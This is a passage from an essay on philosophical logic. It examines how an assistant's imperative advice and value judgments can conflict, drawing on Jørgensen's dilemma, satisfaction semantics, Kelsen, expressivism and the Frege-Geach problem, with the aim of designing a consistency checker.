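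A drawback of this solution is that O(s | d) and the fact that the user is driving do not together imply that the user ought, without qualification, to drive slowly, because the user is at home in the best worlds overall. Critics object that a conditional obligation is of little use if meeting the condition never produces an actual obligation. One answer is to allow the inference once the condition is settled. When the user is on a motorway with no exit for ten miles, we can ignore the worlds where the user is not driving, just as Kratzer ignored the worlds where Robin had not double-parked. "Drive slowly" is then the right advice, without qualification, until the next exit.

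A checker needs the condition as well as the recommendation. Suppose the assistant writes "Don't drive tonight" at eight and then, after the user reports being on the road, "Drive slowly" at eleven. If the checker compares only those two sentences, they will seem to conflict. Two pieces of fallback advice do conflict if they have the same condition and incompatible instructions, as in "If you drive, drive slowly" and "If you drive, drive fast." But different instructions can be compatible if one has a more specific condition. "If you drive, drive slowly" is compatible with "If you drive because your passenger is bleeding heavily, drive fast", since the best worlds with a bleeding passenger may differ from the best worlds with driving in general. In the standard system, d → Os implies that a user who drives should drive slowly even with a bleeding passenger, so a checker that used it would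 wrongly report a contradiction.

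## Imperatives and the question of their truth values

Assistants often advise in the imperative. Suppose one writes "Sell the shares" on Monday and "Don't sell the shares" on Thursday, to the same user and with the same facts. The logics compared so far specify when sentences like "You should sell the shares" are true, but "Sell the shares" seems to be neither true nor false. The two replies look clearly inconsistent, yet if imperatives have no truth value, they cannot contradict each other in the strict sense, because a contradiction needs one true claim and one false one.

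### Jørgensen's dilemma

*Imperatives and logic* (Jørgensen, 1938) starts from Henri Poincaré's argument that science cannot provide a foundation for ethics, because scientific sentences are indicative, moral ones are imperative, and no imperative follows from indicative premises. Jørgensen agreed, and added that an imperative seems unable to take part in an inference even as a premise. By the usual definition, a conclusion follows from premises if it cannot be false when they are true, so premises and conclusions must all be capable of being true or false. It makes no sense to ask whether "Be quiet" is true, and nobody could say how to test it. People can obey or ignore the command, and they can think it justified or not, but none of this makes it true or false.

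Jørgensen then gave an example that seems to show the opposite:

1. Keep your promises.
2. This is a promise of yours.
3. Therefore, keep this promise.

The conclusion seems as inescapable as in an argument made of ordinary statements. It doesn't matter whether the command is a good one, since "Don't keep your promises" leads just as surely to "Don't keep this promise." Alf Ross named the puzzle Jørgensen's dilemma. Vranas (2010) points out in *Imperatives, Logic of* that the dilemma affects inconsistency as well as inference. "Enter" and "Don't enter" seem inconsistent, but we cannot explain this by saying that they are never both true.

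Some philosophers have tried to escape the dilemma by giving imperatives truth values. On one such view, "Enter" includes the assertion that the speaker wants you to enter, so it is true whenever the speaker means it. But a speaker may sincerely say "Enter" and, a minute later, just as sincerely, "Don't enter." Both would then be true, so they would no longer be inconsistent. Hansen adds in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* that on this view every seriously meant imperative would follow from every other.

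Hansen thinks people avoid calling imperatives true or false because imperatives and descriptions have different purposes. When a description doesn't match the world, the description is at fault, but when someone's behaviour doesn't match a command, the behaviour is at fault. Advice fits this scheme less well than commands, since a user who ignores bad advice has done nothing wrong.

### Satisfaction in place of truth

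A natural substitute for truth is *satisfaction*. You satisfy "Enter" if you enter and violate it if you don't. Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey built a logic on this idea in 1939. In the simplest version, two imperatives are inconsistent if nobody could satisfy both, which correctly counts "Enter" and "Don't enter" as inconsistent.

This test fails for conditional imperatives. "If you sing, dance" and "If you don't sing, don't dance" are compatible, but nobody can satisfy both, because each applies only when the other does not. Vranas therefore gives each imperative two conditions, one for satisfaction and one for violation. You satisfy "If it rains, run" if it rains and you run, and you violate it if it rains and you don't run. If it stays dry, you do neither, which Vranas calls *avoiding* the imperative. On this account, two imperatives are inconsistent if you must violate at least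 one of them whatever happens.

| Pair | Can you satisfy both? | Must you violate one? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter / Don't enter | No | Yes | Inconsistent |
| If you sing, dance / If you don't sing, don't dance | No | No | Consistent |
| If you sing, dance / If you sing, don't dance | No | Only if you sing | Conditionally inconsistent |

The last pair is not fully inconsistent because you can comply with both by not singing. That is reasonable for singing, which is up to you. But suppose an assistant writes "If the price falls below £40, sell" and later "If the price falls below £40, don't sell." The user has no control over the price, so a checker should report this pair even though the price may never fall that far. (Vranas says that a pair is conditionally inconsistent if some possible circumstance guarantees a violation. We have to limit this to circumstances like the singing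 or the price. Otherwise almost any pair would qualify, since the user's simply disobeying one instruction is also a possible circumstance.)

Satisfaction also preserves the difference between contradictories and contraries. "Enter" and "Don't enter" are contradictories, because whatever you do, you will satisfy exactly one of them. "Be in Leeds at noon" and "Be in Lyon at noon" are only contraries, since you can violate both by being somewhere else.

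Hansen objects that a logic of satisfaction is about what people do, not what anyone has commanded. In such a logic, "The door is open" follows from "Open the door", because the door is open whenever someone has satisfied the command. Nobody would call that a good inference. Ross's step from "Post the letter" to "Post it or burn it" is also valid in this logic.

This is a serious objection to satisfaction as a theory of inference, but a much less serious one to its use as a test of conflict. We can tell that "Enter" and "Don't enter" conflict by noticing that nobody can carry out both, without deriving a new command from either. But this is what we have been calling a practical conflict, so satisfaction explains why the two commands are incompatible without showing that either is mistaken.

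Vranas also discusses *bindingness* as a substitute for truth. "Enter" is binding if there is an undefeated reason for you to enter. This is closer to what a user wants to know about advice, but it does not settle whether "Enter" and "Stay out" can both be binding. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas can say that you sometimes have an undefeated reason for each.

### Splitting the content from the command

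Jørgensen took his solution from Walter Dubislav, who had noticed that every imperative has a matching description of the world in which someone has carried it out. For "Enter," the description is "You enter." Dubislav proposed that one imperative follows from another when its description follows from the other's. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* (Hilpinen, 2006) compares two ways of matching imperatives with statements. Jørgensen's preferred way puts the command sign outside brackets, as in !(you enter), and applies ordinary logic only to what is inside them.

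R. M. Hare developed this into a general theory of sentences. "Enter" and "You are going to enter" have the same content, your entering, which Hare called the *descriptor*. They differ in the *dictor*, the part that makes the sentence a command or a statement. Hare thought most logic concerns only descriptors, so imperatives need no special logic. On this view, "Enter" and "Don't enter" are inconsistent because their contents contradict each other, as do those of "You are going to enter" and "You are not going to enter".

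Contradictory contents do not always produce a conflict. "You may enter" and "You may stay outside" are compatible, although the actions they permit contradict each other. Hansen makes a similar point about inference. If a man is staying at his sister's place in San Francisco, he is staying in San Francisco, but someone can doubt that he is at his sister's without doubting that he is in the city. Hare's method therefore works only if we already know that the speaker is demanding the content rather than permitting or doubting it.

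Vranas objects that "If it rains, run" seems to need two contents, one for the rain and one for the running. With a single content, an imperative can be satisfied or violated but never avoided. Some philosophers accept this and say that you satisfy "If it rains, run" whenever it stays dry. Its single content is then "It doesn't rain or you run", and they get much the same results as Vranas for the pairs about singing and dancing. This way of speaking is slightly odd, since an investor who did nothing would have followed the advice to sell below £40 if the price never fell that low.

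Compound instructions cause more trouble. In an example Hansen discusses, the neighbours have complained about noise, so someone says, "Close the window and play the piano." Dubislav's method allows us to infer "Play the piano." But playing with the window open would cause the problem the speaker wanted to avoid, so it wouldn't even partly satisfy the request. A checker that splits compound advice into single instructions can make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant writes "Sell the shares and pay off the loan", and later "Don't sell the shares unless you use the money to pay off the loan". The two are compatible, but the checker would find a conflict if it had stored "Sell the shares" on its own.

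### Norms and statements about norms

The other way to match an imperative with a statement is to report the command. In *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright (1963) uses the sentence "You may park your car in front of my house." It is neither true nor false when a householder uses it to give permission, but it is true or false when someone uses it to tell a visitor what the parking regulations are. Von Wright calls the permission a *norm* and the claim that such a norm exists a *norm-proposition*.

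Norm-propositions, which report imperatives and other norms, obey ordinary logic, but they don't preserve the inconsistency between the norms they report. "Someone has commanded you to enter" and "Someone has commanded you not to enter" can both be true. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin made this point about the law. A legislator can enact two incompatible norms, and the statements that accurately report them are still consistent. They concluded that the logic of norms is different from the logic of norm-propositions. Similarly, two entries in an assistant's log, "On Monday the assistant recommended selling" and "On Thursday the assistant recommended not selling", can both be true.

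Hilpinen replies that a command and a correct report of it have the same content. When someone with the right authority says "Risto, close the door", this makes it true that Risto is required to close the door, and a bystander who later says that he is required to do so asserts the same thing. The context supplies the legal or moral system, which is not part of what the speaker says. If Hilpinen is right, norms and norm-propositions have a single logic. The contents of "Enter" and "Don't enter" are "You are required to enter" and "You are required not to enter", which are incompatible in the standard logic of obligation.

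This reply faces a difficulty, because an authority might issue both commands. If each command makes its own content true, two incompatible propositions are true. Hilpinen leaves it to legal philosophy to say when a command is valid, so a defender could say that the later command cancels the earlier one. The problem doesn't arise for an assistant, because writing "Sell the shares" doesn't oblige the user to sell. If the advice has the kind of content Hilpinen describes, that content is true or false for other reasons.

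Philosophers also disagree about whether "Don't enter" is the negation of "Enter". Vranas says it is, because you satisfy one exactly when you violate the other. In a later chapter of the same book, von Wright instead takes the negation of a command to open the window to be a permission to leave it closed. He wanted each norm to have only one negation and to be the negation of its own negation. A prohibition on opening the window already negates the permission to open it, so it cannot also negate the command. This repeats the earlier disagreement about where to put the "not", since Vranas negates the act (O¬A) and von Wright negates the requirement (¬OA). English has no plain imperative for the second, so a speaker who wants to withdraw "Enter" without forbidding entry has to say something like "You needn't enter."

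### Kelsen's change of mind

Lawyers have a practical interest in whether two incompatible norms can both be in force. According to Munzer's *Validity and Legal Conflicts*, some arguments that valid legal rules cannot conflict reflect the belief that such a conflict would be a logical contradiction. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen held a view of this kind in 1960, when he wrote that a conflict of norms is "just as meaningless as a logical contradiction". Carpentier's *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* (2020) describes how he had changed his mind by 1962.

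On Kelsen's later view, two conflicting norms are both valid until someone repeals one or both, whereas one of two contradictory descriptions is false from the start. Suppose one law orders fire inspectors to enter a building whenever an alarm sounds, and another forbids anyone to enter during an alarm. Both laws are in force, so the inspectors will break one whatever they do. Many legal systems have a rule that the later law prevails, but Kelsen considers this rule a law that a country may or may not have, not a principle of logic.

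Carpentier objects that if "It is forbidden to enter" and "It is not forbidden to enter" both correctly describe the content of valid norms, then two contradictory statements are true. Kelsen can reply that legal statements report which norms are valid. "There is a valid norm that requires entry" is not the negation of "There is a valid norm that forbids entry", so both can be true. But this is the norm-proposition again, and the inspectors cannot learn from it what to do.

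Carpentier also argues that courts often resolve a conflict between laws by not applying one of them to the case, without repealing either. For this reason, Carpentier defines a conflict by whether a court can apply both norms rather than whether people can obey both. If one law requires people to enter a building and another permits them to remain outside, someone who enters complies with both. But a court could not apply both laws in deciding whether to punish someone who stayed outside.

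Kelsen's view works well for an assistant that reports rules. If the assistant writes that the fire code requires entry and the safety code forbids it, both reports may be accurate. The view works less well for advice. If the assistant says "Sell the shares" on Monday, the user can disregard the advice without anyone repealing it, and it would be strange to say that the advice remains in force.

Kelsen also denied that logic alone can produce a norm. On his view, even if by law everyone who commits a certain crime ought to go to prison, and Laura has committed it, the norm that Laura ought to go to prison is not valid until a judge issues it. Sievers (2016), in *Playing with Philosophical Puzzles*, objects that this does not explain moral rules or everyday imperatives, where nobody has the role of the judge. When we infer "Keep this promise" from "Keep your promises", we don't wait for anyone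 to issue it.

### Two theories from linguistics

The linguist Magdalena Kaufmann, who earlier published as Magdalena Schwager, analyses imperatives as modal statements. On this analysis, "Enter" expresses roughly what "You should enter" expresses in Kratzer's semantics, but the imperative also requires that the speaker count as an authority on the matter and that the hearer be deciding what to do. As with the two replies about the job, "Enter" and "Don't enter" are contraries if the modal base and the ordering source are the same for both.

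The obvious objection to giving imperatives truth values is that nobody answers "Enter" with "That's false." According to Kaufmann, calling the imperative false would challenge the speaker's authority, which the use of an imperative takes for granted, so hearers object in other ways, such as by saying "No, I won't." Vranas also distinguishes imperatives from modal statements, because "You must run" implies that there is a reason for you to run, while "Run" doesn't. Vranas notes that some philosophers reject the implication even for "You must run." This objection has less force against advice, because someone who sincerely advises you to sell the shares does suggest that you have a reason to.

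Paul Portner denies that imperatives express statements. On his theory, each person in a conversation has a to-do list, and saying "Enter" puts entering on the hearer's list, much as an assertion adds to the information the speakers share. Hearers act reasonably if they do as much on their lists as they can. Saying "Enter" and then "Don't enter" puts two incompatible items on the list. Neither item is false, but the hearer can no longer use the list to decide what to do.

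Permissions are a problem for this theory. Suppose a host has told you "Don't enter" and then says, "Oh, all right, enter." The host has given you a choice, but under the theory you now seem to have conflicting instructions. Portner answers that conflicting items can amount to permission, because neither option is then better according to the list. This explains the host's permission, but makes it hard to distinguish from two incompatible orders given by a confused host. The list is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from something else, such as the speaker's tone or what the hearer had asked.

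### Rules that are not sentences

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, doesn't treat norms as sentences. A norm is a pair (a, x), read "if a is the case, x is required". A pair of this kind is no more true or false than a pair of shoes. Given a set of norms G and some facts A, the simplest version of the logic computes

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))),

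where Cn means "everything that follows from". We first draw all the consequences of the facts. Next, we pick out every norm whose condition is among those consequences and collect what it requires. Finally, we draw the consequences of those requirements.

For "Enter" and "Don't enter", the condition is always met, so the output contains both entering and not entering. The logic then explodes, as the standard system does without axiom D. Makinson and van der Torre therefore added constraints. We look for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent, and here there are two, one containing "Enter" and the other "Don't enter". As with Horty's extensions, we can accept what follows from either set or only what follows from both. The method also handles "If you sing, dance" and "If you sing, don't dance" well, since they produce no conflict until someone sings.

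This approach produces a list of what the norms require, and a sentence that reports such a requirement is an ordinary statement. One can fairly object that this is not a logic in which one imperative follows from another. Hansen considers this the right result, because he thinks logic can only describe what people ought to do according to the imperatives they have been given. In his example, a passenger who believes the airport is to the north tells a taxi driver, "Drive me to the airport". If "Drive north" followed from this, a driver who went north would have done what the passenger asked. But if the airport is actually to the south-west, the passenger will rightly complain.

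A checker can use input/output logic without settling whether imperatives imply each other, but it must keep facts separate from norms. Otherwise it might store "Drive north" as the assistant's advice and then report a conflict when someone corrects the map and the assistant writes "Drive south-west."

### One form for commands, permissions and wishes

So far we have assumed that "Enter" and "Don't enter" are both commands or both advice, but the grammar doesn't guarantee this. Von Wright lists prayers ("Give us this day our daily bread"), requests and warnings ("Don't trust him") among the uses of the imperative. A traffic light that reads "Cross now" gives pedestrians permission, and von Wright takes it to be short for "Cross now if you wish." We can add good wishes, such as "Have a safe trip", where the speaker asks very little of the hearer. Vranas notes that an imperative sentence can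 even make a statement. "Marry in haste and repent at leisure" warns people about hasty marriages and does not tell anyone to marry.

Two opposed imperatives may therefore be two permissions. Suppose the user writes on Monday, "I'd like to sell the shares. Is there any reason not to?", and the assistant replies, "No, go ahead and sell them." On Thursday the user writes, "I'd rather hold on to them after all. Is that all right?", and the assistant replies, "Yes, don't sell them." The assistant has said only that either choice is acceptable, and PA and P¬A are compatible. Yet the replies are inconsistent by the satisfaction test, because nobody can both sell the shares and not sell them, and by Hare's method, because their contents contradict each other.

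Some imperatives state what a goal requires. Von Wright contrasts "If you want to make the hut habitable, heat it", which gives a means to an end, with "If it starts raining, shut the window", which is an order. "If you want less risk, sell the shares" and "If you want to stay invested, don't sell them" are like the hut sentence, so both can be right, as with the earlier advice to take a taxi and to take the bus.

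### Rewriting "Do X" as "You should do X"

Most consistency checkers compare statements, so it is practical to rewrite "Sell the shares" as "You should sell the shares" before comparing. Jo, Visser and colleagues examined how often this rewriting works in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (2020). They took 191 sentences that a parser had identified as imperatives in the 2016 US presidential debates and in Reddit comments about them. They then judged by hand whether adding "should" kept the original meaning and, if it did, whether the result was what the speaker was mainly arguing for.

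Adding "should" kept the meaning of 74% of the imperatives. Of those rewritten sentences, 80% expressed content that mattered to the argument, so the method captured the speaker's point in about three-fifths of the original sample. Many of the failures came from parser errors, including mistaking sentences with a missing subject, such as "Thank you" and "Doesn't work", for imperatives. Others came from the way people use imperatives in arguments.

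| Imperative | With "should" | What the speaker is asserting |
|---|---|---|
| Take away some of the pressure placed on it | Someone should take away some of the pressure | The same |
| Let's solve this problem in an international way | We should solve it in an international way | The same |
| Let's talk about the real issues facing America | We should talk about the real issues | There are real issues facing America |
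| Look how bad the system is | You should look how bad the system is | The system is bad |

A list of difficult verbs would help only partly, because the same verb can express the speaker's point in one imperative and not in another. This is true of "let", the most common main verb in the sample, and of "take". "Take clean energy", said to introduce an example, does not recommend taking anything. Jo and colleagues suggest that annotators first decide what kind of imperative they have, and then whether its verb expresses the speaker's point.

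These percentages come from political argument, and advice from an assistant may give quite different ones. An assistant is less likely to say things like "Look how bad the system is", but it often grants permission or wishes the user well. "Go ahead and sell them" should become "You may sell them", and a checker that writes "You should sell them" instead will turn two compatible permissions into a conflict. Jo and colleagues' test would catch this change in meaning, but only if someone reads the user's question along with the reply.

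When rewriting imperatives as "should" statements preserves the advice, "Sell the shares" and "Don't sell the shares" become "You should sell the shares" (OA) and "You should not sell the shares" (O¬A). These are at most contraries, since both can be false. But the checker can compare their truth values only if "should" statements have truth values, which expressivists deny.

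## Value judgments and disagreement in attitude

Expressivists hold that value judgments express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. If they are right, we cannot explain why two value judgments clash just by saying that they cannot both be true, any more than we could with two imperatives. Suppose a colleague has padded an expense claim and asks Maya to keep quiet about it. On Monday Maya says, "Honesty matters more than loyalty." On Thursday she says, "Loyalty matters more than honesty." Or suppose Maya says only the first and her friend Tom says the second.

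"Honesty matters more than loyalty" and "Loyalty matters more than honesty" could both be false, because honesty and loyalty might matter equally. The statements are therefore at most contraries. Philosophers disagree about whether they are contraries at all, and about whether it makes a difference if one person or two people make them. We can assume for now that one thing can't matter both more and less than another.

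### Realism and faultless disagreement

Realists hold that there is a fact about which value matters more, and that it doesn't depend on who is speaking. On this view, at least one of the statements is false, whether Maya made both or she and Tom made one each.

Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives a short argument that seems to commit everyone to a similar conclusion. Suppose Maya believes that honesty matters more and Tom believes that it does not. If honesty does matter more, Tom's belief is untrue, and if it does not, Maya's is. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The argument works for any topic, so there could never be a *faultless disagreement*, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake.

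Many people think that disagreements about taste are often ones in which neither person is at fault. We assume somebody has miscounted when two people disagree about how many people are in a room, but we don't look for an error when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Crispin Wright proposed a milder form of realism in 1992, on which both people may have reasoned flawlessly even though one of them has a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because a flawless thinker whose evidence didn't settle the question should have withheld judgment. But Kölbel also thinks the intuition that neither person is at fault is strongest for taste, so disagreements about sardines are a better case against realism than disagreements about honesty.

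### Contextualism and the lost disagreement

Speaker-relative contextualists say that Maya and Tom do not really disagree. In the simplest version of their view, "Honesty matters more than loyalty" means roughly "My values rank honesty above loyalty," so Maya's and Tom's statements can both be true. If Maya made both statements at the same time, at least one would be false, but if her values changed between Monday and Thursday, both were true.

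As with "ought", the main objection is that Tom could naturally reply "No, you're wrong." The problem also arises for one person over time. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, recalls saying at age ten that fish sticks are delicious. He now says they are not, and thinks he disagrees with his past self. Kölbel imagines believing on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he thinks the first belief was false and the second was true. A contextualist has to say both beliefs were true.

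MacFarlane argues that contextualists cannot fully solve the problem by appealing to a standard shared within a conversation, because people also disagree across conversations. Suppose one research group concludes that an epidemic probably came from birds, and another group, unaware of the first, concludes that it probably did not. Anyone who read both reports would say that the groups disagree, even though they never talked to each other. Two separate sessions with an adviser are also different conversations.

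### Relativism

Relativists agree with realists that Tom rejects the very claim that Maya accepts, but they think its truth depends on a perspective, much as they think the truth of an "ought" claim depends on a body of information. The argument against faultless disagreement assumes that it is a mistake to believe something untrue. Kölbel replaces this with the principle that it is a mistake to believe something untrue *from one's own perspective*, and the argument then fails. If it is true from Maya's perspective that honesty matters more, but not from Tom's, neither has made a mistake.

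Maya's statements cannot both be true from a single perspective, so if she made them together, at least one was a mistake. If her perspective changed during the week, each could have been faultless when she made it, although on Thursday she should call Monday's statement false.

This may not give us real disagreement. Andy Egan, another relativist, treats "Sydney is nearby" as a claim whose truth varies with location. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, notes that if Egan accepts it in Canberra and you reject it in Boston, the two of you do not disagree. So disagreement takes more than one person accepting a claim that another rejects. MacFarlane adds that the acceptance and the rejection must not both be accurate as judged from any one standpoint, but Dreier replies that we could define accuracy so that this holds for "nearby" too. MacFarlane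 also suggests that we treat differences of taste as controversies because controversy is uncomfortable and pushes us to coordinate our attitudes. Dreier thinks this explanation is backwards, since Tom feels challenged by Maya only if he already sees her as disagreeing with him.

Relativism can also make disagreement too easy to ignore. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, describes this problem for moral relativists who hold that disagreements between communities are always faultless. If Tom's view is never evidence that Maya has made a mistake, she has no reason to reconsider when she hears it.

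### Stevenson's two kinds of disagreement

A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, thought that people never really dispute questions of value, only related questions of fact. Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who developed a similar theory from the 1930s, thought that people do dispute questions of value, and he distinguished two kinds of disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates them with a couple, Smith and Jones. If Smith believes their anniversary is in June and Jones believes it is in July, they *disagree in belief*, because their beliefs cannot both be true. If Smith wants to eat at a restaurant with music and Jones wants to eat with Smith somewhere quiet, they *disagree in attitude*, because they cannot both get what they want.

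Moral disputes usually involve both disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. A union and a company that argue about wages may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, and they also want different outcomes. Stevenson thought the second disagreement makes the dispute ethical, because it could continue after the two sides agreed on all the facts.

On this view, Maya and Tom can disagree even if neither has a false belief. But their attitudes must concern the same thing. If Maya wants only to be honest herself, and Tom wants only to be loyal himself, they can both get what they want. They disagree in attitude if, for example, Maya wants people in general to put honesty first and Tom wants them to put loyalty first. Stevenson treated a person's uncertainty as disagreement with themselves, which fits Maya if she is torn between the two values, but not if she only changed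 her attitude on Wednesday.

### The Frege-Geach problem

An account of what people express when they assert "Lying is wrong" does not yet explain what the words mean inside a longer sentence. Peter Geach raised this problem with an argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Someone can accept the second line without disapproving of lying, so "lying is wrong" does not express disapproval there. But if the words change meaning between the first line and the second, the argument fails for the same reason as one that uses "bank" for a riverbank and then for a lender.

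R. M. Hare replied that the words keep their meaning if a rule determines the attitude a whole sentence expresses from the attitudes that go with its parts. Most later expressivists have adopted this reply, but they then need to supply the rule and show that it gives the right logic. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, argues that they should begin with the easiest case, explaining why "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" are inconsistent.

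### Too few places for "not"

Nicholas Unwin showed that even this case is hard. We can put "not" in three places in "Jon thinks lying is wrong", but in only two places in "Jon disapproves of lying". The last column of the table gives Schroeder's solution.

| Sentence | Jon's view | In terms of disapproval | In terms of being for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon thinks lying is wrong | Lying is forbidden | Jon disapproves of lying | Jon is for blaming people for lying |
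| Jon does *not* think lying is wrong | He may have no view | Jon does not disapprove of lying | Jon is not for blaming people for lying |
| Jon thinks lying is *not* wrong | Lying is permitted | ? | Jon is for not blaming people for lying |
| Jon thinks *not* lying is wrong | Lying is obligatory | Jon disapproves of not lying | Jon is for blaming people for not lying |

"Lying is not wrong" cannot express disapproval of something else, x. For that disapproval to conflict with disapproval of lying, x would have to be incompatible with lying. By the same reasoning, "Not lying is not wrong" would express disapproval of some y that is incompatible with not lying. Then x could occur only without lying and y only with it, so x and y would be incompatible, and the two sentences would be inconsistent. But the sentences are consistent, because lying might be optional.

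Expressivists have therefore tended to add a second attitude, tolerance, which "Lying is not wrong" expresses toward lying. Schroeder objects that this doesn't explain why tolerating lying is inconsistent with disapproving of it. In *A-type* inconsistency, someone has the same attitude toward incompatible contents, such as intending to go and intending not to go. This kind is familiar, but it doesn't arise for every attitude. There is nothing wrong with wondering whether it will rain and wondering whether it won't. In *B-type* inconsistency, someone has two different attitudes toward the same content, such as disapproving of lying and tolerating it. If these are separate, basic attitudes, it is unclear why nobody can consistently have both. Longer sentences would also need further attitudes, each with its own unexplained conflicts.

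Schroeder analyses disapproval of lying as a general attitude, *being for*, directed at blaming people for lying. This creates the missing place for "not". Disapproval and tolerance of lying become the same attitude toward incompatible contents, blaming and not blaming, so the B-type inconsistency becomes A-type. The analysis also gives a rule for longer sentences, which makes Geach's argument valid.

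Schroeder extends this to comparisons, so that "Stealing is better than murdering" expresses being for preferring stealing to murdering. By analogy, Maya's first statement expresses being for preferring honesty to loyalty. "Honesty does not matter more" expresses being for *not* preferring honesty to loyalty, and preferring and not preferring are incompatible by logic alone. Tom's statement expresses being for preferring loyalty to honesty, which is incompatible with what Maya is for only if nobody can prefer each value to the other at the same time. Expressivists therefore need an extra premise for contraries that they don't need for contradictories.

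Schroeder claims that only a solution with this structure can work. *Moral expressivism and sentential negation* rejects that claim and defends two other accounts. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism* (2014) argues that the problem arises only for the examples expressivists usually choose. Schroeder acknowledges that his solution might not extend to a language that mixes normative and descriptive words, as ordinary advice does.

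### Gibbard's plans

In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), the expressivist Allan Gibbard describes normative beliefs as states of planning, or restrictions on such states. The plans cover other people's circumstances as well as one's own. In Dreier's example, when Cleo says "Anthony ought to give battle", she expresses a plan to give battle if she were in exactly Anthony's position. This explains how Tom can disagree with Maya even if he will never face her choice. Each has a plan for what to do in her position, and nobody could carry out both.

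To build a logic, Gibbard uses *hyperplans*, which specify what to do in every possible situation. Each judgment corresponds to the set of hyperplans it allows. Maya's first statement allows only hyperplans that put honesty first, and Tom's allows only those that put loyalty first. No hyperplan is in both sets, so the statements are inconsistent. An argument is valid if its conclusion allows every hyperplan that its premises allow.

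The negation problem returns when someone thinks that either choice is acceptable. A set that contains both kinds of hyperplan doesn't capture this view, because it represents someone who hasn't decided. Dreier illustrates the difference with invitations that can be handwritten or printed. Someone who is undecided and then settles on handwriting has made a decision, but someone who thought both were fine and now thinks only handwriting will do has changed her mind.

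Dreier's repair, as Schroeder describes it, allows hyperplans that are indifferent between options. "Honesty and loyalty matter equally" could then correspond to hyperplans that treat them as tied. Schroeder replies that we still need to explain the B-type inconsistency between being indifferent between lying and not lying and thinking that lying is wrong.

### Minimal truth

Expressivists can still use the word "true". On a *minimal* notion of truth, to call a claim true is just to assert it. Someone who thinks that honesty matters more than loyalty can therefore add that this is true, without supposing that any moral fact makes it so. Expressivists can also say that Maya's and Tom's statements cannot both be true, and that "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" strictly contradict each other. To say which statement is false, they have to take a moral position themselves.

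Dreier objects that truth conditions of this minimal kind "do not explain disagreement but merely record it". If we did not already understand why two attitudes clash, putting "it is true that" in front of each would not help.

Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, suggest that expressivists should explain what it is to *think* that two moral sentences are inconsistent. They develop this for hybrid expressivism, on which thinking that lying is wrong combines disapproval of actions with some feature, such as causing harm, and a belief that lying has that feature. Thinking that lying cannot be both wrong and not wrong might then combine approval of certain qualities in an adviser with a belief that no adviser with those qualities could accept both sentences. An adviser who accepted both would have to believe that lying has the feature and that it lacks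 it. So anyone who wants advisers to have consistent factual beliefs is committed to treating the two sentences as inconsistent. Bex-Priestley and Gamester admit that they show only this commitment, which is weaker than proving the inconsistency directly. They also report that no purely expressivist solution to the Frege–Geach problem has come close to consensus.

Expressivists who accept ordinary logic give up faultless disagreement. Kölbel's argument applies to them even without the word "true", because they will presumably agree that if lying is not wrong, it is a mistake to think it is. They then reach the same verdict on Maya and Tom as the realist, but explain it differently.

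| Theory | Maya makes both statements at once | Maya's outlook changes between them | Maya makes one and Tom the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | At least one is false | At least one is false | At least one is false |
| Speaker-relative contextualism | At least one is false | Both can be true | Both can be true, and they do not disagree |
| Relativism | At least one is a mistake | Both can be faultless | They disagree, and both can be faultless |
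| Expressivism | Her attitudes are inconsistent | She has changed her mind | They disagree in attitude |
| Expressivism with minimal truth | At least one is false | At least one is false | They disagree in attitude, and at least one statement is false |

### What "better than" requires

These verdicts depend on "matters more than" being *asymmetric*, meaning that if A matters more than B, then B does not matter more than A. Comparatives in general seem to work this way. Two boxes, for example, cannot each be heavier than the other. But asymmetry only rules out both statements being true if they make the same comparison. Maya may have meant that honesty matters more when public money is involved, and Tom that loyalty matters more between friends, so both could be right. If each meant "in every case", the statements are contraries, and anyone who agrees with W. D. Ross that moral rules have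 no fixed order will think that both are false.

Most philosophers also take "better than" to be *transitive*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. John Broome regards this as part of the logic of comparatives. Suppose, then, that someone makes three judgments:

1. Honesty matters more than loyalty.
2. Loyalty matters more than kindness.
3. Kindness matters more than honesty.

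The first two judgments imply, by transitivity, that honesty matters more than kindness. By asymmetry, this is incompatible with the third judgment, that kindness matters more than honesty. At least one of the three is therefore false, although any two are compatible. The cycle does not show which are false, and all three would be false if the values mattered equally.

Comparisons can form a cycle even when each one is made correctly. Suppose an adviser calls one job better than another whenever it wins on most criteria. From best to worst, three jobs rank A, B, C on pay, B, C, A on hours, and C, A, B on interest. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two criteria out of three. The adviser has applied the rule correctly every time, so if "better" is transitive, the rule is at fault.

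Cyclic preferences are also a problem for theories that explain value judgments through preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement, can start with A and pay to swap it for C, then for B, then for A again. This "money pump" is a reason to avoid such preferences, but it does not show that they are impossible. A person who foresaw the sequence might also refuse the first swap.

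Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" is always transitive. They imagine a series of pains, each slightly milder than the one before but much longer. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the very long mild headache at the end does not seem worse than the years of torture at the start. Defenders of transitivity answer that one of the steps must be an improvement, however unlikely that seems. Temkin thinks different considerations may be relevant to different pairs, in which case the judgments could form a cycle without any of them being false.

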